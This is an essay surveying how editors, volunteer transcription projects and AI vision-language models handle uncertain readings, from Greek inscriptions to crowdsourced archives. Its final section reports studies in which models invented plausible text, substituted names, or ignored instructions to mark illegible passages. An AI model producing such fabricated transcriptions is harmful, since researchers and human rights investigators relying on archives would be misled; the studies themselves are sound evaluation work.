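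Meritt had a good example of gradual improvement, a damaged piece of a tribute list that successive scholars had restored better and better. Dow called this splendid progress but credited it to growing knowledge of the available space and of the names of small cities. He is probably right, but the early guesses may also have encouraged people to look.

Dow's main objection was that free restoration shifts the work to the reader. Solid and speculative restorations look identical, so a careful reader has to investigate each one. One historian had given up and accepted "only what is on the stone", rejecting everything in brackets, including the good restorations.

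Checking is slow even for an expert. Meritt had read the end of a man's name as "-khimenes", with two letters missing before it, and A. E. Raubitschek completed it in an index as Erkhimenes. Dow searched a series of reference books and found no Greek of that name. He then examined a squeeze, a paper impression of an inscription, and saw that the surviving letters were "-kimenes", so the name was Alkimenes, which is well attested. The brackets around the guess had been correct, but no sign showed that the letters outside them were wrong.

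The harm a bad restoration does depends on its content. Restoring a stock formula assumes only that a clerk and a mason followed the usual wording, and Dow thought an undetected mistake there did little damage. Restoring a fact is more serious. In the tribute list for 443/2 BC, Meritt, McGregor and their co-editor H. T. Wade-Gery filled eighteen lines with the names of cities and the amounts they paid, although not a letter or numeral of those lines survives. They granted that the order might be slightly wrong but thought the list would still show a student which cities had paid. Dow agreed that those cities very probably paid that year. But the amounts came from thousands of people, and drought, disease, storms or local unrest could have reduced any of them. The editors themselves had written that irregular payments in other lists had shaken their confidence in some of the restored figures.

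Another restoration, in Meritt's text of a decree of 425/4 BC, introduced a board of lawmakers otherwise unknown at that date and gave it the power to summon courts. As far as Dow knew, only one other kind of official ever had that power. For a reader who didn't already know this, the brackets would be the only warning of a major new claim about Athenian government.

Verse is even harder to restore, because the editor has to match one particular poet's words. In a 1951 article quoted in Laudator Temporis Acti's *Lacunae in Verse Inscriptions* (2015), Dow allowed some certainty where a gap is short and parts of the missing words survive. But a scholar who restores a whole important word is claiming to write the same verse as the original author, which Dow called "a mere game". He still saw some use in it, since a restored line can prove that the surviving readings and measurements are possible.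 Meritt defended restoring decrees on similar grounds.

Dow's compromise gives editors four ways to print a restoration:

| How the editor prints it | What it means | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| [text] | Certain, or beyond reasonable doubt | Common formulas and independently attested facts |
| [text?] | Definitely probable | Formulas with too few parallels, and reasonably likely facts |
| Brackets without question marks, under a heading such as "Conjectural restoration" | The restorations are conjectures | Texts that would otherwise need many question marks |
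| In the commentary only | A rough idea of the missing text | Gaps of unknown length, and wording that doesn't fit |

Kirchner had already used the question mark occasionally, and scholars of Bronze Age tablets had recommended it in the early 1960s. Dow considered a double question mark for restorations that are merely possible, but decided that it would complicate matters and that such suggestions belonged in the commentary.

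He expected some editors to complain that "bristling question marks" would mar their texts. He replied that these editors would rather mislead many readers than print an ugly page. He offered them the heading "out of pure charity".

Dow also argued, more practically, that under the free system nobody could blame an editor for anything in brackets as long as it fitted the space. Once the question mark was available, leaving it out would be a public claim of certainty, which editors would have good reason to explain. He admitted that editors would always be tempted to give themselves the benefit of the doubt, and thought only the pressure of opinion could stop them.

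The scheme has three levels of confidence, since the heading only replaces a large number of question marks. The boundaries between the levels are vague. "Definite probability" could mean 60% or 95%, so the question mark has the same weakness that Youtie found in the dot. Unlike plain brackets, though, it separates what the editor is sure of from what the editor only thinks likely.

Dow therefore wanted the mark on a damaged letter to show the state of the evidence, and the mark for a missing letter to show the editor's final judgement of probability. It makes sense to treat the two differently, because a reader who doubts a dotted letter can look at a photograph and form an opinion. When the letter is missing, there is nothing to look at, so the editor's overall judgement is the most useful information available.

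### When readers ignore the brackets

Some readers drop the signs when they copy a text. In a 1909 article for a German encyclopaedia of antiquity, J. Oehler quoted two inscriptions as describing the Athenian officials who supervised the law courts as "elected". Only the last letter of that word survives. R. Neubauer had supplied the rest, and W. Dittenberger, whom Oehler cited in support, had explicitly rejected that restoration. Oehler printed the word without brackets, so his readers could not tell that it was a disputed restoration. Dow thought the officials probably were elected, but he knew of no specific evidence for it, and the gap probably held something else.

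Faulty restorations spread especially through reference works. Albert Henrichs complained that the passages standard reference works quote from *On Piety*, by the Epicurean philosopher Philodemus, contain many bad conjectures by an earlier scholar, Philippson.

Readers can also ignore the brackets. Voula Tsouna, in *The Ethics of Philodemus* (2007), credits David Sedley with the term "bracket blindness" for this. In a passage quoted in Kalosyni's *Discussion on Philodemus Fragments* (2024), Tsouna defines it as overlooking the brackets around restored text and so basing interpretations on slim or non-existent evidence. In her own translations, she brackets only heavily restored passages and omits the brackets where she is confident of the restoration. Her brackets therefore show her final judgement rather than exactly what survives. Readers may well pay more attention to a few brackets than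 to hundreds, but they can't tell which of the unbracketed words an editor supplied.

Even specialists who know the signs well can disagree sharply about how far to trust a restoration. In the late 1980s two historians of Macedonia, N. G. L. Hammond and E. Badian, began a long quarrel over a broken inscription from Philippi in northern Greece. Hammond, in *The King and the Land in the Macedonian Kingdom*, describes it as a decision by Alexander the Great on the use of lands that his father, Philip II, had given. The opening lines, which concern an embassy to Alexander, have large gaps. Editors had restored the title "king" before his name, and Hammond called this "almost certain". The title mattered because historians disagree about when Macedonian kings began to use it officially.

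Badian objected in 1989 that this was "history from square brackets". Scholars had restored the title because they believed the kings used it, and the restored text then seemed to confirm their belief. In *Alexander and Philippi* (1993), Badian repeated the argument. He added that the belief might be true and that a new inscription could confirm it, but he denied that any genuine evidence for it existed yet.

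Hammond had meanwhile defended himself in *Inscriptions concerning Philippi and Calindoea in the reign of Alexander the Great* (1990), whose main points Badian quotes. Hammond argued that the gap before Alexander's name must contain the word "to" and some description of Alexander, which makes "to king Alexander" almost certain. He found Badian's alternatives pointless. One had the ambassadors going "jointly", which he considered redundant because an embassy always represents a community. He also turned the charge back on Badian, writing that the worst restorations rest on very few surviving letters and are "inspired by a historical theory", and citing Badian's as examples. Badian had suggested that four damaged letters in the first line belonged to "Persis", the Persian heartland, which would place the embassy deep in Asia.

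Badian replied that "to" could just as well stand directly before the name, leaving the rest of the gap for something else. He had claimed only that his own suggestions were possible, not certain, and that was enough to show that Hammond's weren't inevitable. He also pointed out that Hammond had "confidently" dated Alexander's ruling to the winter of 335–334 BC, then two years later had given a quite different date just as confidently.

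Bettermann (2025), in *Der König kehrt zurück*, re-examined the stone, old squeezes and notes that the epigraphist Edson made in 1938, before four of the nine fragments disappeared. Comparable inscriptions sometimes give Alexander the title and sometimes don't, so Bettermann leaves "king" out, which supports Badian. But he rejects "Persis", because the supposed delta at the end has its horizontal stroke too high and Edson saw only an upright where the rho should be. Bettermann thinks a date before the Persian campaign is much more likely, which is closer to Hammond's view. He leaves the first four lines unrestored.

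Another epigraphist, Hatzopoulos, had also restored "Persis". He dated the inscription to 330 BC and took it as proof that Alexander considered the war over after capturing Persepolis and meant to go home. According to Bettermann, this date rests on a doubtful reading of one letter, the delta. Bettermann prints the restored word with dots on all four surviving letters and the rest in brackets. Hatzopoulos understood these signs as well as anyone, but he still based a theory about Alexander's plans on that word.

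### Restorations that scholars could check

Scholars can sometimes check a restoration when a new fragment turns up or somebody examines the stone again. Dow reports one of his own failures. He had restored fourteen whole lines of an Athenian inscription to estimate the height of the slab, and from that the number of slots in the allotment machine on its other side, which the Athenians used to choose people by lot. A reviewer, M. Feyel, was troubled by so much conjecture. New fragments then suggested that the restoration was two lines too long, and in 1962 Dow confirmed this by joining the fragments across 61 lines. The inscription had left out some of the usual phrases, so he had gone wrong with formulas, the kind of text he considered safest to restore. The error made little difference to his reconstruction of the machine. Dow thought that Feyel had been hasty, but also that he himself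 should have labelled the lines more plainly as conjectural.

Later examination has supported other restorations. P. Graindor had restored Nero's name on a slab from which it had been chiselled out. Dow then made out most of the first N on a squeeze and the foot of the second in a photograph. Graindor had good grounds for his guess, because Nero's name had also been erased from the other Athenian inscriptions that mentioned him. The only alternative he considered, the name of the emperor Gaius, barely fitted the space.

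Literary papyri provide similar tests. Turner's 1971 lectures, *The Papyrologist at Work*, include a new copy of the opening of Menander's comedy *Misoumenos*. He calls it an excellent example of "the perils of over-hasty restoration", including his own.

None of these scholars gives a count. Youtie says new manuscripts have confirmed "many" conjectures in classical texts, while Dow wrote in 1951 that scholars had "occasionally" proved such corrections right. Both could be true, since neither says how many conjectures failed. Individual cases can't replace a count, because people tend to write about the memorable ones, and few would bother to mention a new fragment that merely confirms a stock phrase.

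Dow's question mark would make a proper count possible. As new fragments turned up, someone could compare how often restorations printed with and without the mark proved right. If editors used it well, nearly all the unmarked restorations would prove right, and noticeably fewer of the marked ones would.

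## How volunteer transcription projects record and combine doubt

Many libraries and archives ask members of the public to type up scanned letters, diaries and registers online. Few of these volunteers have training in editing, so the projects give them far fewer signs for marking doubt than the Leiden system has. But several people often read the same page, so project staff can find uncertain readings from the volunteers' disagreements as well as from the doubts they mark.

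### The signs volunteers use

The US National Archives' *Transcription Tips* has one of the simplest schemes. A volunteer who can't make out a word types "[illegible]", and there is no sign for a doubtful reading. Comments go in a separate field. The main aim is to make the records easier to search, and notes about doubt do little to help with that. The tips also encourage volunteers to work out hard words from context. In one letter the second character of a word could be an o or a u, but only "lowest" fits, so the volunteer types "lowest", where a papyrologist might well have put a dot under the o to mark the doubt.

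The Library of Congress' *Transcription Quick Tips*, a handout for beginners, has no sign for doubt either. It uses square brackets for words the writer crossed out, as in "It was [difficult] hard to believe". A papyrologist would take those brackets to mean that an editor had restored "difficult" where it was missing from the page.

Douglass Day's *Transcribe Douglass Instructions* (2024) adapts the Library of Congress's rules for an event devoted to the letters of the abolitionist Frederick Douglass. Volunteers type "[?]" for a word they can't read. If they can read only the first letter of "always", they type "[a?????]", with one question mark for each unread letter, much like a papyrologist's dots. They may also make a best guess, but they have no sign to mark it, so it looks like any other word. The Library designed its transcription platform to build trust and be approachable, which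 may be why it asks beginners to learn so few signs.

Other projects keep more of the scholarly distinctions. The Library of Virginia marks a guess with a question mark, as in "[town?]", and an unreadable word as "[illegible]". Swem Library at William & Mary, a university in Virginia, uses "[?]" for an unreadable word, "[tho...?]" for a partly read one and "[...]" for text lost to damage or missing pages, which preserves the Leiden distinction between unclear text and missing text. Transcribers following the American Philosophical Society's *Transcription Conventions and Guidelines* type one underscore per illegible character and log their best guesses for a supervisor.

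Transcribe Bentham, a University College London project, comes closest to what professional editors do. Its volunteers transcribe the papers of the philosopher Jeremy Bentham and add TEI tags as they type, including `unclear` for doubtful readings.

### Names that a search can half match

Two British genealogy projects have a notation of their own. FreeBMD covers civil records of births, marriages and deaths, and FreeREG covers parish registers. FreeBMD's *Hints and Help For Beginners* lists the main signs, which have rough equivalents in the Leiden system:

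| What the volunteer sees | What the volunteer types | Closest Leiden sign |
|---|---|---|
| An l or a t | `[lt]` | A dotted letter, with the alternative in the notes |
| Probably a b | `[b_]` | ḅ |
| Three unreadable letters | `___` | Three dots |
| Two or three unreadable letters | `_{2,3}` | A range, such as 2–3 |
| An unknown number of unreadable letters | `*` | Dashes |
| Either a letter or an ink blot | `_{0,1}` | None |

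FromThePage, a company that runs a transcription platform, points out that the usual conventions for editing historical documents have no sign for "either an a or a u". In the genealogists' notation, a volunteer who can't choose between Brumfield and Bramfield types `Br[au]mfield`. EpiDoc can also record such alternatives, but only with longer tags.

The notation borrows from regular expressions, the patterns programmers use to search text. Normally the person searching writes the pattern, but here the volunteer stores it, and a program can test whether a searched name fits. Brumfield and Bramfield both fit, but Bremfield doesn't. Neither search would have found the entry if the volunteer had typed "[illegible]", and a search for Brumfield would have missed it if the volunteer had guessed Bramfield.

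This only works if volunteers mark the doubt in the name itself. FreeBMD's *Comments in Transcriptions* gives an example of what not to do, in which a volunteer added a comment that a name "could be Charles Wiggett or Charles Higgett". The volunteer should have used the notation, presumably as `[WH]iggett`. FreeREG's *dealing with uncertainty* limits the notation in dates because it can interfere with searches for a range of years. For example, `18_4` could be any of ten years from 1804 to 1894, so a program can't determine whether it falls between 1820 and 1850.

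The notation doesn't record why a character is uncertain. A transcriber may type the same underscore for a hole, a smudge or an oddly written letter. The cause matters little to someone looking for an ancestor, but a scholar would want to know it when deciding whether to order a better photograph.

### One transcript or several

Brumfield (2012), in *Quality Control for Crowdsourced Transcription*, divides projects into two groups. In single-track projects, volunteers take turns revising one transcript. In multi-track projects, several volunteers transcribe the same image independently, and software compares the results. Projects usually use the single-track method for long letters, because two good transcripts of a whole page differ in dozens of trivial ways. Short entries in forms and logbooks are easier to compare.

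In a single-track project, a doubt mark is mainly a request for help. Douglass Day's reviewers fill in any words the first volunteer couldn't read, and nobody may review their own page. The mark disappears once somebody thinks they have solved the problem. Brumfield also describes a project, Written Rummage, that tested its reviewers by planting extra words in the transcripts. If a reviewer removed them, the project assumed that the reviewer had probably corrected the real mistakes too.

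In a multi-track project, where several people transcribe the same text independently, disagreement can expose doubts that nobody marked. The simplest version has two readers and an expert who settles their differences. Old Weather, which transcribes ships' logbooks, originally collected ten readings of each entry. Its team reduced the number after finding that three were just as good.

### Merging the readings

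Old Weather runs on Zooniverse, the largest platform for online volunteer research. Another Zooniverse project, Ancient Lives, applied the same idea to papyri from Oxyrhynchus, with volunteers identifying individual Greek characters. A later Zooniverse project, Anti-Slavery Manuscripts, covers nearly 12,000 letters at the Boston Public Library. *Individual vs. Collaborative Methods of Crowdsourced Transcription* (Blickhan, Krawczyk and colleagues, 2019) explains how that project merges volunteers' transcriptions of whole lines of handwriting.

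Each volunteer marks both ends of a line on the image and types what it says. The software groups marks that lie close together, on the assumption that they belong to the same line. It then splits each version at the spaces and aligns the words. Here is one of the team's examples, without the tags for crossed-out text:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
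| One volunteer | & | tell | who | I | know- | | I | can | not | think |
| Three volunteers | & | tell | what | I | know | - | I | cannot | | think |
| Most votes | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

The software takes the most popular word in each column, adds up the votes for those words, and divides by the number of words, which gives a consensus score of 33/10, or 3.3. A line with a score of 3 or more counts as complete, and the software greys it out so that volunteers move on to other lines.

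But the merged line reads "I cannot not think". The stray "not" has only one vote, and the software keeps it because the team found that dropping such words often removed ones that belonged there. A reviewer can delete an extra word more easily than notice a missing one. The score of 3.3 doesn't reveal the problem because it averages one weak word with nine strong ones. The votes for each word would show a reviewer where it is.

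The threshold also doesn't depend on how many people read the line. In another example, four of the five volunteers left out the space after a tag, which disrupted the alignment. The merged line was nonsense, with the name Angelina in it twice, but it scored 3.125 and passed.

Low scores can be misleading too. One letter-writer used the margins of a printed circular, and the software merged the circular's small, tightly spaced lines into one. An expert typed the separate lines correctly in a transcription supplied for comparison, but the software still treated 14 of them as rival versions of a single line, which scored 1.78. So a low score means something went wrong, but not necessarily that the writing was hard to read.

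If a letter never reaches agreement, the project retires it after 15 people have worked on it. The scores stay in the data, so the research team can pick out the weakest lines for an expert. *On Improving Error & Quality in Crowdsourced Transcription* (Bastida, 2022) presents a webinar in which staff from other projects described similar arrangements. Austin Mast, a biologist who works on museum specimen labels, also found that three readers were usually enough. His team's software flags the fields where readers disagree, and experts look only at those. The Missouri State Archives sends its disputes to a third reader. John Dougan, who works on the project, said that people's accuracy scores plummet when they become third readers, because they get all the entries other readers found hard.

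### Tuesday, Thursday or unclear

Suppose five volunteers read the day at the top of a letter. Three type "Tuesday", one types "Thursday" and one types "unclear". The level of agreement depends on how the project treats "unclear".

| How the project counts "unclear" | Agreement on "Tuesday" |
|---|---|
| As a separate reading | 3/5, or 0.6 |
| As no vote | 3/4, or 0.75 |
| As half a vote for each day | 3.5/5, or 0.7 |

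If the project sends every word below two thirds to an expert, this choice determines whether anybody looks at the word again. It makes no difference under the rule in Anti-Slavery Manuscripts, because the software doesn't divide by the number of readers. "Tuesday" has three votes, so the word is complete.

Suppose three of five volunteers read a word as "Tuesday", one reads it as "Thursday", and one marks it "unclear". Ignoring the fifth volunteer loses evidence, because the others are more likely to have misread a word that someone couldn't read. But counting "unclear" as a rival reading treats it as a vote against "Tuesday", when the volunteer only meant that they couldn't tell. It's probably best to store all three counts and choose how to combine them later, once experts have checked enough words to show which method predicts errors best.

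None of these fractions is the probability that the word is "Tuesday". Suppose the two days were equally likely at first, and each volunteer who chose a day had an 80% chance of being right, independently of the others. Each vote would then multiply the odds of the day it named by four. Three votes for Tuesday and one for the other day would give odds of 16 to 1 in favour of Tuesday, or a probability of about 94%, well above any figure in the table.

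Volunteers' readings of the same ink aren't independent, though. If the writer squashed the letters of "Thursday" so badly that three quarters of readers see "Tuesday", the project should expect a three-to-one vote for the wrong answer. Another thousand readers wouldn't help, since about 750 of them would also type "Tuesday". Checking a calendar would help more. If the letter is dated 4 March 1841, the word should be "Thursday", unless the writer made a mistake.

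### Errors that readers share

Old handwriting has many features that mislead modern readers. For example, they often mistake the long s, an old form of the letter, for an f. If three volunteers all type "houfe" for "house", they agree perfectly on a wrong reading.

Mast came across a larger test by accident, when a fault in the image files led volunteers to transcribe the same plant label 2,820 times. Some mistakes were far more common than others, and volunteers misspelled "integrifolium" much more often than "sedum". Mast never published the figures, so it isn't clear whether any wrong spelling came close to winning the vote.

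Brumfield classified a thousand errors in volunteers' transcriptions of Missouri's 1970 death certificates and found varied causes. Some volunteers misread a word, such as "bland" as "blood". Some looked back at the wrong part of the form and typed, for example, the county, Barton, instead of the surname, Bartlow. Others changed an unusual name to a common one, such as Annettie to Annette. One typed "Nekvub Hewek" for Melvin Jewel because their right hand was one key too far to the left.

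Voting should work well on that last kind, because two people are very unlikely to make the same slip. It should work less well on Annettie, since several people may make the same correction. Doubt marks are less likely to catch slips, because a person whose hand has slipped usually doesn't notice, while someone who misreads a faint word may at least feel unsure. Brumfield found his errors by looking where two transcriptions differed, so his thousand can't include any mistake that both volunteers made.

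Volunteers can also agree on a transcription when the original page is wrong. When Old Weather's team mapped the ships' recorded positions, some ships appeared to jump from the Indian Ocean to the Himalayas and back. The volunteers had copied the logbooks correctly, but the officers on watch had written east for west, or north for south.

### Letting volunteers see each other's readings

Having volunteers transcribe independently takes extra labour, and Blickhan and colleagues tested whether it was worth it. From January to September 2018, they divided about 3,100 logged-in volunteers into two groups. One group transcribed alone, while the other could open a menu of earlier transcriptions for each line, then submit one unchanged, edit it or type something new. The same software merged the results for both groups.

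The researchers then compared 19 pages from five letters with an expert's transcription. For each line they calculated the character error rate, which is the number of characters they would have to insert, delete or replace to match the expert's version, divided by the length of the line. The collaborative group did better on 14 pages and worse on four, with one tie. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.021, apparently one-sided, so about 0.04 two-sided).

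The group working alone did far worse than the other group on three pages. One of those pages was missing from its data because of a technical fault. On the other two, many volunteers working alone had skipped the cramped handwriting near the bottom. Without those three pages, the result was stronger (p = 0.004). Five letters are still a small sample, and pages written by the same person aren't really separate tests.

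The collaborative group was also faster. It finished 31% more transcription sessions on letters and completed its set in October 2018, when the individual group was less than halfway through. Zooniverse closed the individual version.

The collaborative group's text was better, but its consensus scores are harder to interpret. When its members opened the menu of earlier readings, they submitted one unchanged 81% of the time. The researchers took this as a sign that volunteers produce good transcriptions on their own, which may be true, but people also accept suggestions because they look plausible or save typing. If the first reader types "Tuesday" and two others click on it, the word has three votes from perhaps one careful reading. A score of 3 from people working separately is stronger evidence. The researchers didn't test how well either group's scores predicted errors.

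### What staff had to correct

The best figures for the single-track method come from Transcribe Bentham. *‘Making such bargain’* (Causer, Grint and colleagues, 2018) analysed 4,364 transcripts that volunteers submitted between October 2012 and June 2014. Staff checked each transcript against the manuscript, counted their changes and timed themselves. The transcripts contained about 1.18 million words, and staff made 13,279 changes to the text, or roughly one for every 89 words. They did not change the text of 46% of the transcripts.

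They had to change the tags more often, 21,056 times in all. In July 2013 the project introduced an editing screen that let volunteers preview how their tags would look.

| | Before the new screen | After |
|---|---|---|
| Words per transcript, without tags | 325 | 248 |
| Changes to the text per transcript | 4.1 | 2.6 |
| Changes to the tags per transcript | 8.1 | 3.5 |
| Average checking time | 6 min 4 s | 2 min 21 s |

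Part of the improvement came from shorter pages, but tag corrections per word still fell by 44%. The volunteers were also more experienced by then, and about a third of the later transcripts were of letters, which tend to have simpler layouts. Even these dedicated volunteers found tagging harder than reading Bentham's poor handwriting, which is a good reason for projects to give beginners only a question mark to mark doubt.

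The error rate of about 1% is probably an underestimate, because the staff started from the volunteer's version and may have accepted wrong words that looked plausible. Causer and colleagues call the checking "unavoidably impressionistic and subjective". They estimate that by the end of the study, checking a page cost about £0.97 of a senior researcher's time, compared with £18.35 for transcribing it from scratch.

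FromThePage has tried to further reduce the work of checking by predicting which pages need it. According to the webinar, its software measures how much an approver changes each page, then averages the changes by volunteer and by document. Staff first check a random sample without seeing who did the work. They can then focus on pages from a careless volunteer or a clerk with terrible handwriting, and approve the rest in bulk. This method estimates doubt from past corrections, so volunteers don't have to mark anything. Brumfield said "We hope it works" but had no results to report yet.

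### Are the flagged words wrong more often?

None of these studies compares the error rate of words that volunteers marked as doubtful with that of unmarked words. Causer and colleagues do describe one transcript with a misplaced doubt mark. The first line contained "Q.S.P", short for Queen's Square Place, Bentham's home. The volunteer typed "I" for the Q and put an `unclear` tag around "S.P", so the tag covered two correct letters and missed the error. The volunteer also typed "respects" for "reports" and "Brumbury" for "Bunbury", apparently without tagging either.

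This example is a single page that the team chose to illustrate the checking process. The misplaced tag would still have drawn a checker's eye to within a letter of the mistake.

Transcribe Bentham's totals don show how often the words volunteers tagged as unclear were wrong, because when staff confirmed a doubtful word they deleted the tag, and that deletion was counted in the same total as the correction of a missing bracket. But the project keeps the earlier versions of its pages, so a researcher could compare them with what the volunteers submitted to see how often staff changed the words inside `unclear` tags. Suppose a sample of 10,000 words had 100 errors, and volunteers had tagged 200 words, 40 of them wrong. The tagged words would be wrong 20% of the time and the untagged ones only about 0.6% of the time. The tags would then be an excellent guide to where to check first, but a reader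 who trusted all the untagged words would still accept the other 60 errors.

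## How models transcribe text they cannot read clearly

Archives now use AI models for much of the work that volunteers do. When a word is blurred, a model, like a volunteer, can guess, leave a gap or mark the reading as doubtful. Transcription is a good place to study this choice because someone can usually check the original page to see which reading was right.

Most recent tests involve vision-language models, which take an image as well as text. Each token they write depends on the image and on the words already written. After "I remain your obedient", such a model would probably give "servant" a high probability even if the rest of the page were blank. Older text-recognition programs depend less on predicting text from the preceding words.

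Context helps with smudged words, as Youtie argued for papyri, but it can also override clear letters. *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (2026) gives the example of a page with the typo "prbolem", which a model may copy out as "problem".

Even models that read handwriting very well sometimes replace what a writer wrote with something more common. *Gemini 3 Solves Handwriting Recognition and it's a Bitter Lesson* (Humphries, 2025) describes a test of Gemini 3 Pro that Humphries ran with Lianne Leddy on fifty English documents from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. Gemini got only 1.67% of characters wrong, but 61% of its errors were replacements of this kind, such as a standard spelling in place of the writer's own. Another 6% were in names and numbers, where context rarely shows, for example, whether a writer put 1765 or 1766.

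Humphries also gives a lower error rate, 0.69%, which leaves out mistakes he considers unimportant. Most of these concern capitals and punctuation, but some occur in ambiguous or illegible text, where a doubt mark would be most useful. His prompt asked for an exact transcription and gave the model no symbol for marking doubt.

### Clear letters that spell nothing

Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues (2026), in *Reading or Guessing?*, tested whether models copy what is on the page when it makes no sense. They altered Ancient Greek and Arabic texts and produced clean page images of the altered versions, so the correct transcription was the implausible one. In one version they shuffled the words of each sentence but left every word intact. In another they scrambled the letters across the whole sentence and kept only the word lengths, which in English could turn "she paid the tax" into "dha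 txei pes aht".

They compared five vision-language models with two traditional recognisers, Tesseract and Kraken. The table shows how many percentage points the character error rate rose above the same system's rate on the unaltered text. Each range runs from the least to the most affected system.

| What changed | Systems | Greek | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word order | Traditional | 0.0 to 0.1 | −0.4 to 0.0 |
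| Word order | Vision-language | 0.2 to 0.6 | 0.0 to 1.7 |
| Letters | Traditional | 2.8 to 6.1 | 2.5 to 5.7 |
| Letters | Vision-language | 12.6 to 42.5 | 10.6 to 26.2 |

Scrambling the letters reduced accuracy more for every vision-language model than for either traditional recogniser, in both languages. Shuffling whole words made little difference, so the models seem to depend more on familiar spellings than on sentences that make sense.

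Karamolegkou and colleagues caution that the models may be worse at reading unfamiliar sequences of letters, rather than "repairing" the text. If a model turns "txei" into "taxi", it has probably made a repair, but if it writes "txci", it has misread a letter. Both raise the error rate. Other studies have also found that models have trouble with unfamiliar material. Kargaran, Nikeghbal, Diesner and others (2026) found that models given an unfamiliar script produce either random noise or characters from a similar, familiar script. *Exploring In-Context Learning for Handwritten Text Recognition* (2026) reports that when an image showed readable letters that didn't form real words, models sometimes wrote a long explanation of why it was too hard to transcribe.

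To separate the two explanations, Karamolegkou and colleagues measured how much the image contributed to each token. They took the logarithm of the token's probability with the image and subtracted the logarithm of its probability without it. If a token has a probability of 0.8 with the image and 0.7 without, the difference is 0.13, and the model would probably have written it anyway. If the probability without the image is 0.01, the difference is 4.4. In Greek text, the image contributed less when olmOCR-2-7B replaced one word with another than when it got an accent wrong, which suggests that the model was relying on language when it replaced words. Qwen3-VL-8B showed the opposite pattern. So two models can make the same kind of mistake for different reasons, and a reader can't tell which from the transcript alone.

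The team also ran all seven systems on real scans of printed books. On the Greek pages, Kraken and the vision-language model LightOnOCR-1B had the same median character error rate, 4.1%, but Kraken transcribed 53% of lines perfectly and LightOnOCR only 27%. Kraken's mistakes were in fewer lines, so a proofreader could leave more of the text alone. Kraken had the advantage of training on similar editions. Tesseract, which hadn't, transcribed only 21% of lines perfectly.

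The vision-language models' mistakes were also harder to spot, because more of them were real words, which a spellchecker won't flag. In Arabic, 45% of the words they misread came out as real words, compared with 22% for Kraken and 34% for Tesseract. The differences in Greek were smaller but in the same direction.

### Invented text in a Uruguayan archive

The Berrutti archive holds microfilm of documents from Uruguay's 1973–1985 military dictatorship, which people use to investigate human rights abuses. Gardella, Mariño and colleagues (2026), in *When Low CER is Not Enough*, ran 17 text-recognition systems on 175 of its pages, most of them typewritten. The scans are pure black and white, with heavy noise and overlapping marks.

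The best system, Qwen 3.6 in its reasoning mode, had a median character error rate of 1.72%, compared with 5.74% for the best traditional system, DocTR. But Qwen's mean was 11.17%, slightly worse than DocTR's 10.23%, because Qwen transcribed most pages very well and failed badly on a few.

Gardella and colleagues found that some vision-language models added people to lists of names, even where the print was clear. Others replaced one person's name with another's, or one country with another. Most of these substitutions also occurred in legible text, so a mark for damaged letters wouldn't have warned the reader. The substitutions also don't raise the error rate much, because a wrong surname may differ from the right one by only a few letters.

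The team told systems that accepted written instructions not to invent missing text and to write "[ilegible]" for anything unreadable. The models still made things up. In one patch with no recoverable text, most of the models shown wrote plausible words. Their words differed, which suggests that comparing several models could reveal such inventions, much as disagreements between volunteers reveal which words are hard to read. Comparison would not help if every model "corrected" the same misspelling.

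The study gives examples, not counts, so it shows that models sometimes ignore the instruction but not how often. It covers only systems the team could run on its own computers, because the archive is too sensitive to send to outside companies.

Commercial assistants can invent text too. In *Comparing AI Models for Document Transcription*, a University of Nebraska–Lincoln staff member asked three of them to transcribe a tree-planting form from 1941. The handwritten remarks apparently read "Ground preparation good, rows running straight and tamping good." Gemini 3 got this right, but Claude described a crew digging holes with augers ahead of the planters, and Copilot praised the soil. The only instruction was "Transcribe this", and one form proves little about how common the problem is, but a forester might plausibly have written the invented remarks. *Lighthouse* (2026), which deals with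 civil rights archives, concludes that losing information is better than fabricating it.

### Asking a model to mark its doubts

Historians have begun to put editorial marks in their prompts. Carleton's *AI Approaches to Handwriting Transcription* describes a student project that used Gemini to transcribe the minutes of eighteenth-century workhouses. One prompt told the model to write "[unclear]" for an unclear word and to put "[?]" after a best guess, which keeps the editor's distinction between a gap and a doubtful reading. The students still noticed errors and uncertain words in the results, but they didn't count them.

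Gemini can also mark uncertain readings without being told to. Cohen (2025), in *The Writing Is on the Wall for Handwriting Recognition*, gave Gemini 3 Pro a letter that the mathematician George Boole wrote in 1850. The model transcribed a name as "Miss Davis' [or Davin's]" and put "[try]" after "take a long walk occasionally", with a note that the word might be "by". On a letter by Jane Austen, who had turned the page and written across her own lines, it put "[?]" after one name and then stopped, with an explanation that the crossed writing obscured the rest. Cohen was impressed, with reason, but he tried only three letters, and Austen's have long been in print, so the model may have memorized some of the text.

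Gemini also used signs inconsistently. Across the three transcripts, it put square brackets around doubtful words, alternative readings, expansions of abbreviations ("y^r [your]") and labels such as "[Body]". Van Groningen had complained of the same confusion in printed editions in 1932. A prompt that defines each sign should help, but models may have few examples to learn from. *Towards an Armenian Epigraphic Corpus* (2026), a project that has a model read printed editions of inscriptions, found square brackets in under 4% of its machine transcriptions, too few to train or test the model on them properly. The brackets also mean different things in different volumes.

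Some models refuse to transcribe an entire image instead of marking the parts they cannot read. In *Benchmarking Vision-Language Models for Urdu Nastaliq Handwriting Recognition* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 declined to transcribe 5 of 2,465 images because the handwriting was too hard to read, and it declined again on each retry. The researchers inspected the five images and found them unusually hard even for a fluent reader, so the refusals seem justified. But refusing also meant that the model did not transcribe any readable letters in those images.

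The largest collection of uncertainty marks made by models comes from transcriptions of the papers of Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, the Russian rocket pioneer. In *A machine-readable catalogue of the Tsiolkovsky papers*, Beskorovainyi (2026) had models transcribe all 51,008 scans and told them to mark uncertain readings with "[?]". The models made 299,939 marks, about six per scan. Handwritten pages had 3.9 marks per hundred words and typed pages only 0.5, so the models clearly followed the instruction to some extent and marked more where reading was harder.

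The marks were useful for sorting pages. Beskorovainyi had written a program to tell handwriting from typing by the shape of the ink, and it had classified all 19 of his test pages correctly. But when he compared its decisions with the number of doubt marks on 4,675 pages, he found that the program had misclassified about one in five.

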